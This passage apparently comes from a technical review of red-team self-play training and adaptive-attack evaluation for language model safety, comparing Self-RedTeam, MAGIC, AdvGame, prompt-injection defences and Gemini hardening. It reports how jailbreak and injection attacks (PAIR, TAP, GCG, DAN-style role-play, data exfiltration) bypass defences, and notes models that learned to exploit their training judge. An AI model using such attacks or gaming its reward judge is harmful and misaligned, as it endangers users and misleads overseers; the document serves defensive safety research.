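An appendix to the Self-RedTeam paper makes the same distinction, describing the theorem as a statement about equilibria rather than a guarantee of reaching one. As some evidence of progress, it reports that the defender's harmlessness win rate settled near 100% during training. But that rate was measured inside the training loop, and it is equally consistent with a weak or outdated attacker. In the paper's own comparison, a defender trained only on fixed attacks also became almost perfectly harmless in training, and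 did so faster than the self-play defender. The paper attributes this to overfitting.

Attacks on the finished Self-RedTeam models still often succeeded. PAIR succeeded on 18.5% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender, down from 30.5% before training, and AutoDAN on 33.6%, down from 55.5%. X-Teaming succeeded on 80% of 50 requests, down from 88%. These are real improvements, but at the theorem's equilibrium all three rates would be zero by the reward model's standard. The tests used different judges from the one used in training, which may explain some of the gap between the near-perfect training results and X-Teaming's 80% success rate, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

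*MAGIC*'s evidence for an equilibrium is a grid of saved attackers tested against saved defenders on 320 harmful requests. Attackers improved early in training, then made less progress as the defender adapted, which *MAGIC* interprets as the game settling into an equilibrium. Yu and colleagues found that MAGIC's attacker itself grew weaker late in training, which suggests another explanation. DACE's attacker also beat the MAGIC defender about four times as often as MAGIC's own attacker did, and at equilibrium no other attacker should be able to do better. MAGIC's attacker trained with a different judge and a slightly different goal, so this doesn't strictly disprove an equilibrium, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

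The order of updates can't explain MAGIC's result either. In its published algorithm, each round trains the defender first and then the attacker, so the final attacker has trained against the final defender. Even so, that attacker was still far from the best available.

### When the defender can't tell what the attacker wants

The theorems also rely on a safe fallback answer. Refusing every request works in the idealised game, but developers need a useful model, so all three methods also train on harmless requests. The Self-RedTeam paper treats this as a constraint that defenders must not refuse harmless questions, and claims that the theorem applies unchanged. However, the proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the constraint does not allow.

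Repairing the proof would require a fallback defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones. It would have to tell them apart from the wording alone, which attackers try to make difficult. AdvGame's theory has the same problem. Its judge scores each answer against the request as it was before the attacker disguised it, so the equilibrium defender's best answer depends on that original request. An appendix to the AdvGame paper acknowledges this dependence, but a real defender sees only the disguised version.

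If an attacker can turn a harmful request and a harmless one into nearly the same prompt, no defender can refuse the first and answer the second. Developers then have to choose how much of each error to accept. The lowest achievable worst case is above zero for any useful defender, and $d^*$ doesn't exist. None of the three papers measures how often such prompts arise in practice. The problem seems likely to matter most for information with both legitimate and criminal uses.

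### Prompts that the attacker never writes

Even where every prompt has a clear right answer, training can only correct answers to the prompts the attacker writes, which are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. *MAGIC*'s condition applies to every prompt, but in its defender updates the attacker writes only one prompt for each sampled request. Self-RedTeam trains on about 26,000 requests and has the attacker rewrite only half of them. AdvGame generates two rewrites for each of 32 requests per step and runs for at most 1,000 steps, which comes to about 64,000 attack prompts if 32 is the size of the whole batch.

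AdvGame partly addresses this in theory. The penalty that keeps its attacker close to its starting point also ensures that every prompt the original attacker could have written keeps a nonzero probability. With unlimited training, every row of the table would therefore eventually receive some correction. But any particular paragraph-long prompt is so improbable that it would almost certainly never appear in 64,000 samples.

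Unlike a table, a real defender produces all its answers from one set of weights, so learning to refuse one disguised request also changes how it treats similar ones. This protects it on unseen prompts and explains why adversarial training works at all on so few examples. But an update that improves one answer can also damage another, so a trade-off is possible again, and the proof that the best defender is the same against every attacker no longer applies.

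AdvGame's Llama-3.1-8B defender shows how uneven this generalisation can be. Its failure rate fell from 58.6% to 6.4% on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on DAN, a set of jailbreaks collected from internet users that tell the model to play a character without restrictions. Three other defences tested in the paper, on the closely related Llama 3, failed on at most 1% of the DAN prompts, so these aren't especially hard to defend against. However, all three defences were more prone to refusing harmless requests on at least one of the two tests of this. A likely explanation for the small improvement on DAN is that AdvGame's attacker rarely wrote prompts of that kind, though the paper doesn't check this.

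The same defender became too cautious with harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, answering 69.9% of them, down from 98.8%. Qwen's rate fell only from 100% to 94.4%. The AdvGame paper attributes the difference to the Llama attacker, which was weaker and covered less of the prompt space, including fewer of the harmless prompts that are hardest to recognise as harmless. If that is right, the training attacker's coverage affects both how often the defender refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies with harmful ones.

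Training both sides together does seem to widen the coverage of attack tactics. In Self-RedTeam, an attacker trained against a frozen defender used the same tactic, out of a list of 35, in 86.3% of its attacks. When both roles were learning, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, which discounts rarely used ones, rose from 1.9 to 4.6. However, most of the list was still little used, and it contains only tactics that people had already seen.

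### How AdvGame keeps the two sides close together

AdvGame comes closest to putting the equilibrium idea into practice. It gives the attacker and defender separate weights, whereas Self-RedTeam uses one model for both roles. Its developers argue that a model able to write harmful attacks on request can't be a safe defender. Separate models also fit the theory better, since a shared model can't change one role while keeping the other fixed.

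Each training step works as follows.

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it in two ways.
2. A judge model checks that each rewrite keeps the original meaning. Rewrites that fail can't win.
3. The defender writes two answers to each remaining prompt.
4. The judge compares the two answers. For a harmful request, it picks the one that better steers away from the request while staying informative. For a harmless request, it picks the more helpful one.
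5. The judge then compares the two prompts by the winning answer that each drew. The attacker wins with the prompt that drew more compliance with a harmful request, or more evasion of a harmless one.
6. Both models take a small step towards their winning outputs and away from their losing ones.

The attacker's goal isn't the exact reverse of the defender's. If it were, the attacker could win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good refusal. Step 5 uses only the defender's better answer to each prompt, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. This partly anticipates the defender's next update, and the developers found it led to a slightly better defender.

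Small simultaneous steps do limit how stale the attacker can become. Suppose that one step changes the defender's failure rate against any attacker by at most $\delta$. With $L$, $d_T$ and $a_T$ as before,

$$\max_a L(d_T, a) - L(d_T, a_T) \;\le\; \big[\max_a L(d_{T-1}, a) - L(d_{T-1}, a_T)\big] + 2\delta.$$

The $2\delta$ on the right is the most that the last defender update can add to the measurement gap. AdvGame's learning rate is one millionth, so $\delta$ should be small. MART updates the defender with full rounds of fine-tuning, so its $\delta$ could be large.

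The bracketed term is the gap that existed before the last step, because the attacker wasn't a best response to the previous defender either. Smaller steps don't reduce this gap and may widen it, since an attacker that updates slightly each time the defender does never searches one fixed defender thoroughly. Joint training therefore addresses staleness relative to the attacker in the loop, but a different attacker might still find many more weaknesses.

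AdvGame also keeps a moving average of each model's weights. These averaged copies generate the prompts and answers used in training, and the algorithm returns them at the end. The paper gives a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means that each new copy is 95% the old copy and 5% the current model, so it averages roughly the last 20 versions. The printed formula reverses these proportions, which would make the copy almost identical to the current model. The usual meaning fits the results better, because removing the copies made the defender much worse.

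If so, AdvGame deliberately trains on slightly outdated play. Its developers suggest that the averaging stops the models from overfitting to recent changes. This resembles the averaging in the three-family example, though it applies to weights rather than strategies.

### What AdvGame's defender withstood

The developers tested their Qwen2.5-7B defender on stored attacks from the HarmBench benchmark and then on attacks run directly against the finished model. TAP, like PAIR, revises readable prompts in response to the defender's answers. GCG uses the defender's weights to search for attack text, which is often unreadable. The last row is for AdvGame's own attacker, saved at the same training step as the defender.

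| Attack | Judge | Original Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, fixed attack set | GPT-4o | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| PAIR, run on each model | Not stated | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP, run on each model | Not stated | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG, run on each model | Not stated | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker, ten tries | HarmBench's default classifier | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

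The 4.7% in the first row is the share of stored prompts that worked, while the 11.3% in the last row is the share of requests for which at least one of ten attack prompts worked. The success rate per attempt in the last row could be anywhere from 1.1% to 11.3%, depending on how many of the ten attempts worked on each vulnerable request. So the rise from 4.7% to 11.3% doesn't show that the loop's attacker was stronger than the stored attacks.

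The most encouraging result for the equilibrium view is that AdvGame's attacker did slightly better against its own defender than PAIR and TAP, two well-known adaptive attacks, if the three tests are roughly comparable. The results on Llama were similar, at 9.7% for AdvGame's attacker, 9.1% for PAIR and 12.8% for TAP. A badly outdated training attacker would probably have fallen further behind.

GCG succeeded more than twice as often as AdvGame's attacker on both models, with success rates of 25.3% on Qwen and 24.4% on Llama. Against GCG, AdvGame's Qwen defender was no better than Self-RedTeam's. AdvGame's developers chose to train only against readable attacks, and they point out that filters can catch unreadable text. GCG also needs access to the weights, which outsiders don't have when a company offers its model only as a service. These are fair reasons to treat GCG separately, but any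 equilibrium AdvGame reached would still cover only the kinds of attack its attacker could write.

Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. PAIR's success rate against Self-RedTeam's Qwen-7B defender was 18.5% in Self-RedTeam's tests, 31.88% in MAGIC's and 37.2% in AdvGame's. MAGIC and AdvGame both used Self-RedTeam's published models, so most of this twofold difference presumably comes from different attack settings and judges.

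Results from *MAGIC* show how much the judge may matter. Its Qwen-7B defender failed on 5.5% of HarmBench's fixed attacks. When the developers ran attacks directly against it, the success rate was 11.25% for GCG, 25.31% for PAIR, 35.63% for TAP and 54.69% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Qwen3Guard, which had also provided the training reward, judged the fixed attacks, while GPT-4o judged the direct ones. On harmful requests with no attack, the failure rate was 1.9% according to Qwen3Guard and 13.44% according to GPT-4o.

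For the original Qwen model, the two judges gave almost the same result on plain requests, 25.0% and 25.62%. They diverged only after safety training. The defender may have learned to satisfy its training judge, but that can't fully explain the divergence, because Self-RedTeam's defender was trained with a different judge and its scores also diverged, at 4.7% and 19.38%. A difference of several points between a fixed test and an adaptive one can't be treated as a measurement gap if the judge changed too.

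### Does training the attacker matter?

If AdvGame's safety came mainly from approaching an equilibrium, its results should be much worse when only one side learns. The developers tested this by training a Qwen defender against an attacker that learned the required output format but received no reward for successful jailbreaks. They also tried removing the moving averages and, separately, having the judge score each answer on its own instead of comparing two.

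| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench, fixed attacks | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No moving averages | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker roughly halved the failure rate on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The moving averages and the pairwise judge mattered far more on all three tests. Much of AdvGame's advantage therefore seems to come from stable training and a better reward signal, which would presumably help even against a fixed opponent.

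Moving averages don't always help, however. AdvGame also has a version that uses GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that works best on the model's own latest outputs. Adding moving averages to that version raised its HarmBench failure rate from 14.9% to 33.6%.

The separate-scoring result also shows that in-loop scores can be misleading. With separate scoring, the attacker and defender both earned higher rewards during training than they did under the full method, but the resulting model was much less safe. The developers suspect that the models had learned to exploit the judge. Training to equilibrium wouldn't fix this, because the equilibrium depends on the judge's rewards.

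All the figures in the table come from fixed prompts, and the paper reports no adaptive attacks on the versions with a component removed. The defender trained against an unskilled attacker might look nearly as good on HarmBench but do much worse against PAIR or TAP. Training the attacker is meant to prepare the defender for attackers that adapt, so comparing the versions under adaptive attacks would best test the equilibrium view.

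The other two papers report different effects from using a learning attacker. In Self-RedTeam, self-play lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's failure rate on WildJailbreak to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% for a defender trained on fixed attacks with the same supplementary data. In MAGIC, the full method had a higher failure rate on WildJailbreak than the version with a frozen attacker (19.8% against 12.7%), but it answered more of the harmless questions in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal (94.5% against 81.2%).

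## The view that only a new attack on the finished model counts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that developers learn how robust a defence is only when an attacker who knows its design makes a serious effort to adapt to it. By this standard, neither a low in-loop score nor a theorem about equilibrium shows that a released model is robust. Only the worst-case score matters, and to estimate it, developers must freeze the defender and run a new attack against it.

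The researchers, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power. They wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break, so they don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. They also accept that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that an evaluation can at best show that a determined attack failed.

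### Lessons from image classifiers

This standard comes from research on image classifiers, programs that label images. Small changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier give the wrong label. Many groups proposed defences, and other researchers soon broke most of them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) recounts that in 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that a family of these defences appeared robust only because of faulty evaluation. The usual attack follows the classifier's gradient, which indicates the pixel changes that increase its error. A defence can make the gradient uninformative, so the attack fails even though many images that fool the classifier still exist.

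In *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues described a common pattern in which researchers tested a defence only against static and fairly weak attacks, and a stronger attack soon defeated it. They concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

The approach that held up better was a form of adversarial training in which an attack optimises new images against the current classifier throughout training. Nasr and colleagues credit it with meaningful robustness, though only against the kinds of attack used in training. This method is itself a red-team training loop, so their argument is about how to test the defender that a loop produces, not whether to use loops.

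### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve recent defences for language models. Ten of the tests were for prompt injection (planted instructions), and only two, on RPO and Circuit Breakers, were for jailbreaks. Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model does office tasks with tools such as email and a calendar.

The study used four kinds of attacker:

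- A search program, in which a language model revised earlier attempts after seeing the target's responses. It had up to 800 queries per scenario.
- A reinforcement learning attacker, which also updated its own weights. It had 32 sessions of five tries for each test case.
- GCG, the gradient-based attack, which they used only on RPO.
- People. More than 500 joined an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

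The reinforcement learning attacker is the most relevant to training loops because its weights adapt to the frozen defender. None of the loops in the first section's table has a reported test of this kind.

In the table below, the AgentDojo rates are the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the underlying model in every AgentDojo row except the MetaSecAlign row, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model.

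| Defence | How it works | Threat | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Injection | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | Injection | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Injection | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Detector | Injection | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | Injection | 26% | 94% |
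| PIGuard | Detector | Injection | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Detector | Injection | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Compares the model's actions with and without the user's request | Injection | 0% | 89% |
| MetaSecAlign | Model trained on attacks | Injection | 5% | 96% |
| StruQ | Model trained on attacks | Injection | No figure | Succeeded in every case |
| Data Sentinel | Detector trained against adaptive attacks | Injection | No figure | Succeeded in every case |
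| RPO | Safety prompt optimised against attacks | Jailbreak | No figure | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Model trained on attacks | Jailbreak | No figure | 100% |

The fixed attack was a poor test even of models with no defence. It never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, while the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Against MetaSecAlign, the fixed attack succeeded in only 5% of scenarios without Spotlighting and 1% with it. A near-zero success rate for the fixed attack can therefore reflect the underlying model more than the defence.

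The fixed attack gets one template and the search gets up to 800 queries, so some of the difference between the columns comes from extra tries. But where the search succeeded against a defended model, it typically needed far fewer than 800, with the median number of queries to the first success ranging from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model.

Adding Spotlighting to GPT-5 Mini cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. PIGuard was the most resistant defence on Gemini, but adding it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%.

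People did better still as a group. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search ran once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

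The competition also shows that the assessment of a defence depends on whether researchers count the share of attacks that succeed or any success at all. In one MELON scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. That result might satisfy a company worried about casual misuse, but it would not satisfy one worried about a single catastrophic leak.

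### Defences trained on attacks

The effect of training on attacks is clearest for MetaSecAlign, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, because Nasr and colleagues attacked both models. Training reduced the fixed template's success rate from 35% of scenarios to 5%, but reduced the adaptive search attack's rate only from 100% to 96%.

Other groups had already found weaknesses in such defences. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Jia and colleagues ran an adapted version of GCG against StruQ and against SecAlign, an earlier relative of MetaSecAlign. The attack's success score against StruQ was close to 100% on one benchmark and between 80% and 100% on another. Its scores against SecAlign were 88% and 46% on the same benchmarks, so SecAlign kept some protection on the second.

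These results don't transfer directly to loops like MAGIC or AdvGame. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on precomputed or weak attacks, whereas a loop keeps producing new attacks against the current defender. Data Sentinel comes closest to a loop, because its developers used a minimax objective to tune the detector against attacks designed to evade it. They reported that it missed almost nothing, even under GCG and some hand-designed adaptive attacks, but the reinforcement learning attacker bypassed it in every case.

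At first, almost all of the attacker's prompts against Data Sentinel failed. Midway through training, the attacker found a few that partly worked, and then it improved rapidly. A team with a smaller budget could have run an adaptive attack, stopped before this improvement and reported that the defence was robust.

However, Data Sentinel is a detector for prompt injection, and the study did not include any jailbreak defender trained in an alternating loop. The best evidence on those defenders is still the adaptive tests in earlier sections, where the results are less one-sided. AdvGame's defender, for example, did about as well against PAIR and TAP as against the attacker it was trained with.

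### Google's second attack on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes something much closer to one round of a training loop on a commercial model. The Google DeepMind team used several automated methods to attack Gemini 2.0 with prompt injections that tried to make it send a user's private information to the attacker. They used the successful attacks to generate thousands more, paired these with safe responses, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the result.

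The team first tested Gemini 2.5 with 1,799 attack prompts that they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved tools that the training had left out. They had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0, but succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The team acknowledges that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped at this test.

They then ran the attack methods again, this time against Gemini 2.5. Each figure below is the share of held-out conversations in which a method's best attack extracted a passport number.

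| Tool and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email (in the training data), TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in the training data), TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Training lowered the average over the six rows from 89% to 42%, which matches the "47% reduction" that Shi and colleagues report if they mean percentage points. It nearly stopped Beam Search, which appends random-looking text, but helped much less against TAP and Actor-Critic, which write ordinary language. TAP remained almost as effective with the calendar tool, so little of the protection against it carried over from the tools used in training.

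The 18% and 94.6% figures aren't directly comparable. The first averages over many old attacks, and the second is for the best new attack that one method found in one scenario. Choosing the best attack raises the rate even without adaptation. The two tests also covered different tools and kinds of private data. Even so, a team that relied on the old attacks would have had no sign that a new one could succeed in almost every calendar conversation.

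Shi and colleagues also can't say how Gemini 2.5 would fare against an unfamiliar attack, because the fresh attacks used the same methods that had produced the training data. In addition, the two models differ in more than this training. The team suspects that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to attack in natural language, in which case the training may have had a larger effect than the table indicates.

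A new attack on the finished model can miss weaknesses that an old attack would expose. In an earlier experiment in the same study, the team tried three attack methods on eight defences for Gemini 2.0, optimising the attacks once against the undefended model and once against the defended one. In 8 of the 24 combinations, the attack optimised against the defended model did worse. The team suspects a problem known from image classifiers, where a defence gives the attacker poor feedback without removing the weakness. A low result from a new attack alone therefore isn't a reliable worst-case score.

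The team also found that a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information was more effective than training. In the calendar scenario, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, compared with 94.6% against the retrained model without it. Using both defences lowered the rate to 6.2%. However, the warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

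### Learning from the defender's replies

Researchers can also let an attacker adapt without retraining it. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML machine learning conference, gives an attacker up to 15 rounds against a defender. The attacker sees its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, while the defender starts each round without that history. Both models' weights stay fixed. The benchmark therefore measures what an attacker can learn within an interaction, not what an attacker retrained on the finished defender would achieve.

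The 21 scenarios mostly involve prompt injection and leaks of private data, rather than requests for harmful information. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in a total of 945 battles. In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of battles, depending on the defender. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly different figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so more rounds would presumably have produced higher rates.

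Jain and colleagues also tested whether attackers learned from earlier attempts or only benefited from having more of them. In three scenarios, an attacker that could see its history succeeded in 13 of 36 battles. Without the history, it succeeded in none, although it had the same 15 attempts. The experiment was small and used selected scenarios, but it is the most direct evidence that adaptation itself can matter. The AdvGame and *The Attacker Moves Second* comparisons can't separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of more attempts.

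The researchers then replayed 62 successful sequences of attacks without letting the attacker change them. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the original defender but only 12% of the time against the other two. Testing a model with attacks collected from another can therefore badly understate its weaknesses. Old attacks may transfer better within a loop, because a defender and its retrained successor are more alike than Opus and Gemini, although training the successor on those attacks would reduce the transfer.

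### What a pass or fail verdict leaves out

One objection to the standard in *The Attacker Moves Second* is that attackers with unlimited resources will break almost any defence, and a test that every defence fails can't help a developer choose between them. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) similarly criticises success rates that ignore the effort an attack takes, and proposes measuring the probability of success within a stated number of strategies and conversational turns.

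Some defences at least partly survive adaptive attacks. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested a guard for AI agents by rerunning the original attack loop against the finished guard, with the same budget and number of refinements. Compared with no guard, the attack's success rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% on privacy and data-flow risks, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% on the hardest category, the integrity of the agent's specifications. A single verdict of "broken" would hide this difference.

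Defences that restrict a model's actions from outside may do better. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each action a model attempts against explicit permissions. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed injection attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The experiment used one small model and one handwritten attack, so a stronger attacker might still succeed. Nasr and colleagues excluded defences that fix the plan of action before the model reads untrusted text, because their attack would have been certain to fail in most scenarios.

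Jailbreak defenders can't easily borrow this approach. A simple rule can block an email that an injected instruction tells a model to send, but when a user asks for dangerous information, the answer itself does the harm. Something has to judge the answer's content, and attackers can often fool that judge as well as the defender. The claim that a determined attacker always wins is therefore more plausible for jailbreaks than for prompt injection, though *The Attacker Moves Second* tested only two jailbreak defences.

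Reporting success rates for several numbers of attempts is more informative than reporting only whether an attack broke the model. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. They describe this as climbing towards certainty, but the rate rises more slowly than it would if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, in which case a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The difference suggests that some targets are much harder than others, which neither the one-attempt rate nor a verdict of "broken" would show.

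A failed retest also doesn't mean that the original research was wrong. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-evaluates published jailbreak defences with attacks fitted to each one, and presents this as a harder test than the original rather than a correction. A developer who claimed only that a filter stops gibberish suffixes may have been right. Readers make a mistake when they treat such a claim as evidence about every attacker.

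A stronger attack does not correct every fault in an evaluation. *0%, 45%, or 99%* examines how much credit a guardrail deserves for refusals. With the same attack, prompts, defence and judge, the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in either three of four test conditions or none, depending on what text the guardrail could read during scoring, a problem that a stronger attack would not have revealed.

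### Raising the attacker's cost

Real attackers have limited time and money, so a defence that only makes attacks take more of either could still prevent harm. Nasr and colleagues set this question aside by assuming a well-resourced attacker, though they agree that a defence can protect a system if attacks require enough resources, as in cryptography.

*TRACE* (2026) offers a simple way to measure cost. If an attacker spends an average of $\bar b$ queries on each harmful request, and succeeds on a share $\text{ASR}$ of requests, then each success costs

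$$\hat c = \frac{\bar b}{\text{ASR}}.$$

Dividing the attacker's effort per success on the defended model by the effort per success on the undefended one shows how much the defence multiplies that effort. Suppose an attacker uses 20 queries per request on the undefended model and succeeds on 80% of requests, which is 25 queries per success. If a defence raises the number of queries per request to 100 and cuts the success rate to 40%, the attacker needs 250 queries per success, ten times as many.

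The cost of finding a jailbreak differs greatly between commercial models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that work on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, random combinations of known techniques produced one for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

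This is good evidence that safeguards can make low-effort attacks much harder, which a verdict that all models are breakable would obscure. But the test deliberately excludes attacks that adapt to the target, so the two models without a universal jailbreak haven't passed the test that *The Attacker Moves Second* calls for. An attacker can also turn to a weaker model, as Timm and colleagues point out, in which case one company's spending on safeguards may do little to prevent misuse overall.

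Training a defender on attacks has produced only small measured increases in the number of queries needed to beat it. The search attack needed a median of 14 queries to beat Llama 3.3 70B and 37 to beat MetaSecAlign. Against Gemini, TAP used fewer queries to find its best attack after the retraining. The number fell from 2,700 to 2,160 in the email scenario and from 4,320 to 2,160 in the calendar scenario. Its best email attack was weaker than before, but its best calendar attack was nearly as strong.

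The cost argument is also weaker when attacks can be reused. Shi and colleagues concentrated on attacks that work across many users and conversations, and estimated that a highly successful one against Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to create. Reusing such a prompt costs almost nothing, so even an expensive search may be worthwhile if the prompt keeps working. The value of raising the cost therefore depends partly on how quickly developers notice and block a successful attack.

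### Research attackers and real ones

The attackers in these studies had some advantages that outsiders usually lack. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program the detectors' confidence scores, and several of their reinforcement learning attacks used the target model's internal probabilities. Shi and colleagues assumed that no system limited or monitored the attacker's queries, and that Gemini always retrieved the planted text. They also attacked the model without the guardrails used in Google's products. Success rates against the deployed systems would probably be lower.

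These advantages weren't decisive, though. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search program succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowing how the defence worked and in 95% with full knowledge. The people in the competition had only limited information and feedback, yet as a group they succeeded everywhere the search program did. They had prize money to motivate them, but a criminal may have more to gain.

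Some research attackers are weaker than real ones. Those in *Adaptive Adversaries* were commercial models that sometimes refused to write attacks, which Jain and colleagues list as a limitation. Attacks that count as adaptive also have very different query budgets. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows an attacker 10 rounds of queries, while one of the attacks on Gemini 2.0 used more than 125,000 queries.

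A weak but realistic attacker may find where a model is vulnerable, even if it greatly underestimates how vulnerable the model is. In the FAR.AI tests, combinations of known techniques chosen by experts produced universal jailbreaks in 77% of attempts on Grok 4.5, compared with 6% for random combinations. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the rates were 46% and 2%. Yet across the ten pairings of these two models with the five areas of harm, experts and random search succeeded in largely the same places, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Neither method adapted to the target, so this agreement may not hold for an attacker that does.

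## The view that the defender should be trained to move first

A fresh attack on the finished model can reveal a bad final update, but it doesn't repair the model. Another approach is to train the defender to move first, as it will after release, so that each update accounts for how attackers will respond. Game theorists call this commitment, and a game in which a leader moves first and a follower responds is called a Stackelberg game. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026) gives AI red-teaming as an example, because companies deploy a model before users look for ways to misuse it.

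Some loops train the defender to move second, although it moves first after release. In *MAGIC*, the defender learns to respond to a frozen attacker and the attacker learns to anticipate the defender's reaction, so the attacker moves first during training.

### The leader's gradient

Let $d$ and $a$ now stand for the weights of the defender and the attacker, and let $r(d)$ be the attacker's best response to $d$. Training against a frozen attacker follows the ordinary gradient $\partial L/\partial d$, which measures how the success rate changes as the defender's weights change and the attacker's stay put. A leader needs the total derivative, which also counts the attacker's reaction:

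$$\frac{\mathrm{d}L(d, r(d))}{\mathrm{d}d} \;=\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial d} \;+\; \left(\frac{\mathrm{d}r}{\mathrm{d}d}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}, \qquad \text{evaluated at } a = r(d).$$

The second term combines how the attacker responds with how much that response changes the success rate. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) analyses training with this gradient in general leader-follower games. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) applies it to an agent that learns a task while an adversary interferes.

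Calculating the reaction $\mathrm{d}r/\mathrm{d}d$ exactly requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every attacker parameter. For an attacker with 3 billion parameters, that matrix has nine quintillion entries, so developers would have to approximate the reaction.

The second term vanishes if the attacker's only goal is to maximise $L$ and it has fully best-responded to the current defender. No small change in $a$ can then raise $L$, so $\partial L/\partial a = 0$, and the leader's gradient is the ordinary gradient however strongly the attacker would react.

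A small example shows why freshness matters. Suppose the attacker chooses a number $a$, the defender chooses a number $d$, and the loss is $L = 2ad - a^2$. The best attack is $a = d$, which gives $L = d^2$, so the best defender is $d = 0$. At $d = 1$, a fresh attacker plays $a = 1$. The ordinary gradient in $d$ is then $2a = 2$, which matches the slope of $d^2$, so the defender correctly lowers $d$. A stale attacker that had adapted to $d = -1$ would still play $a = -1$. The gradient would be $-2$, so the defender would raise $d$ and do worse against the next fresh attacker.

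The second term doesn't vanish if the attacker's objective also includes something else, like the bonuses in DACE. If the attacker in the example maximises $L + a$, its best response becomes $a = d + \tfrac12$. A defender that follows the ordinary gradient then settles at $d = -\tfrac12$, where $L = 0$, while one that accounts for the attacker's reaction stays at $d = 0$ and gets a better result, $L = -\tfrac14$. Using fresh attackers doesn't fix this error by itself.

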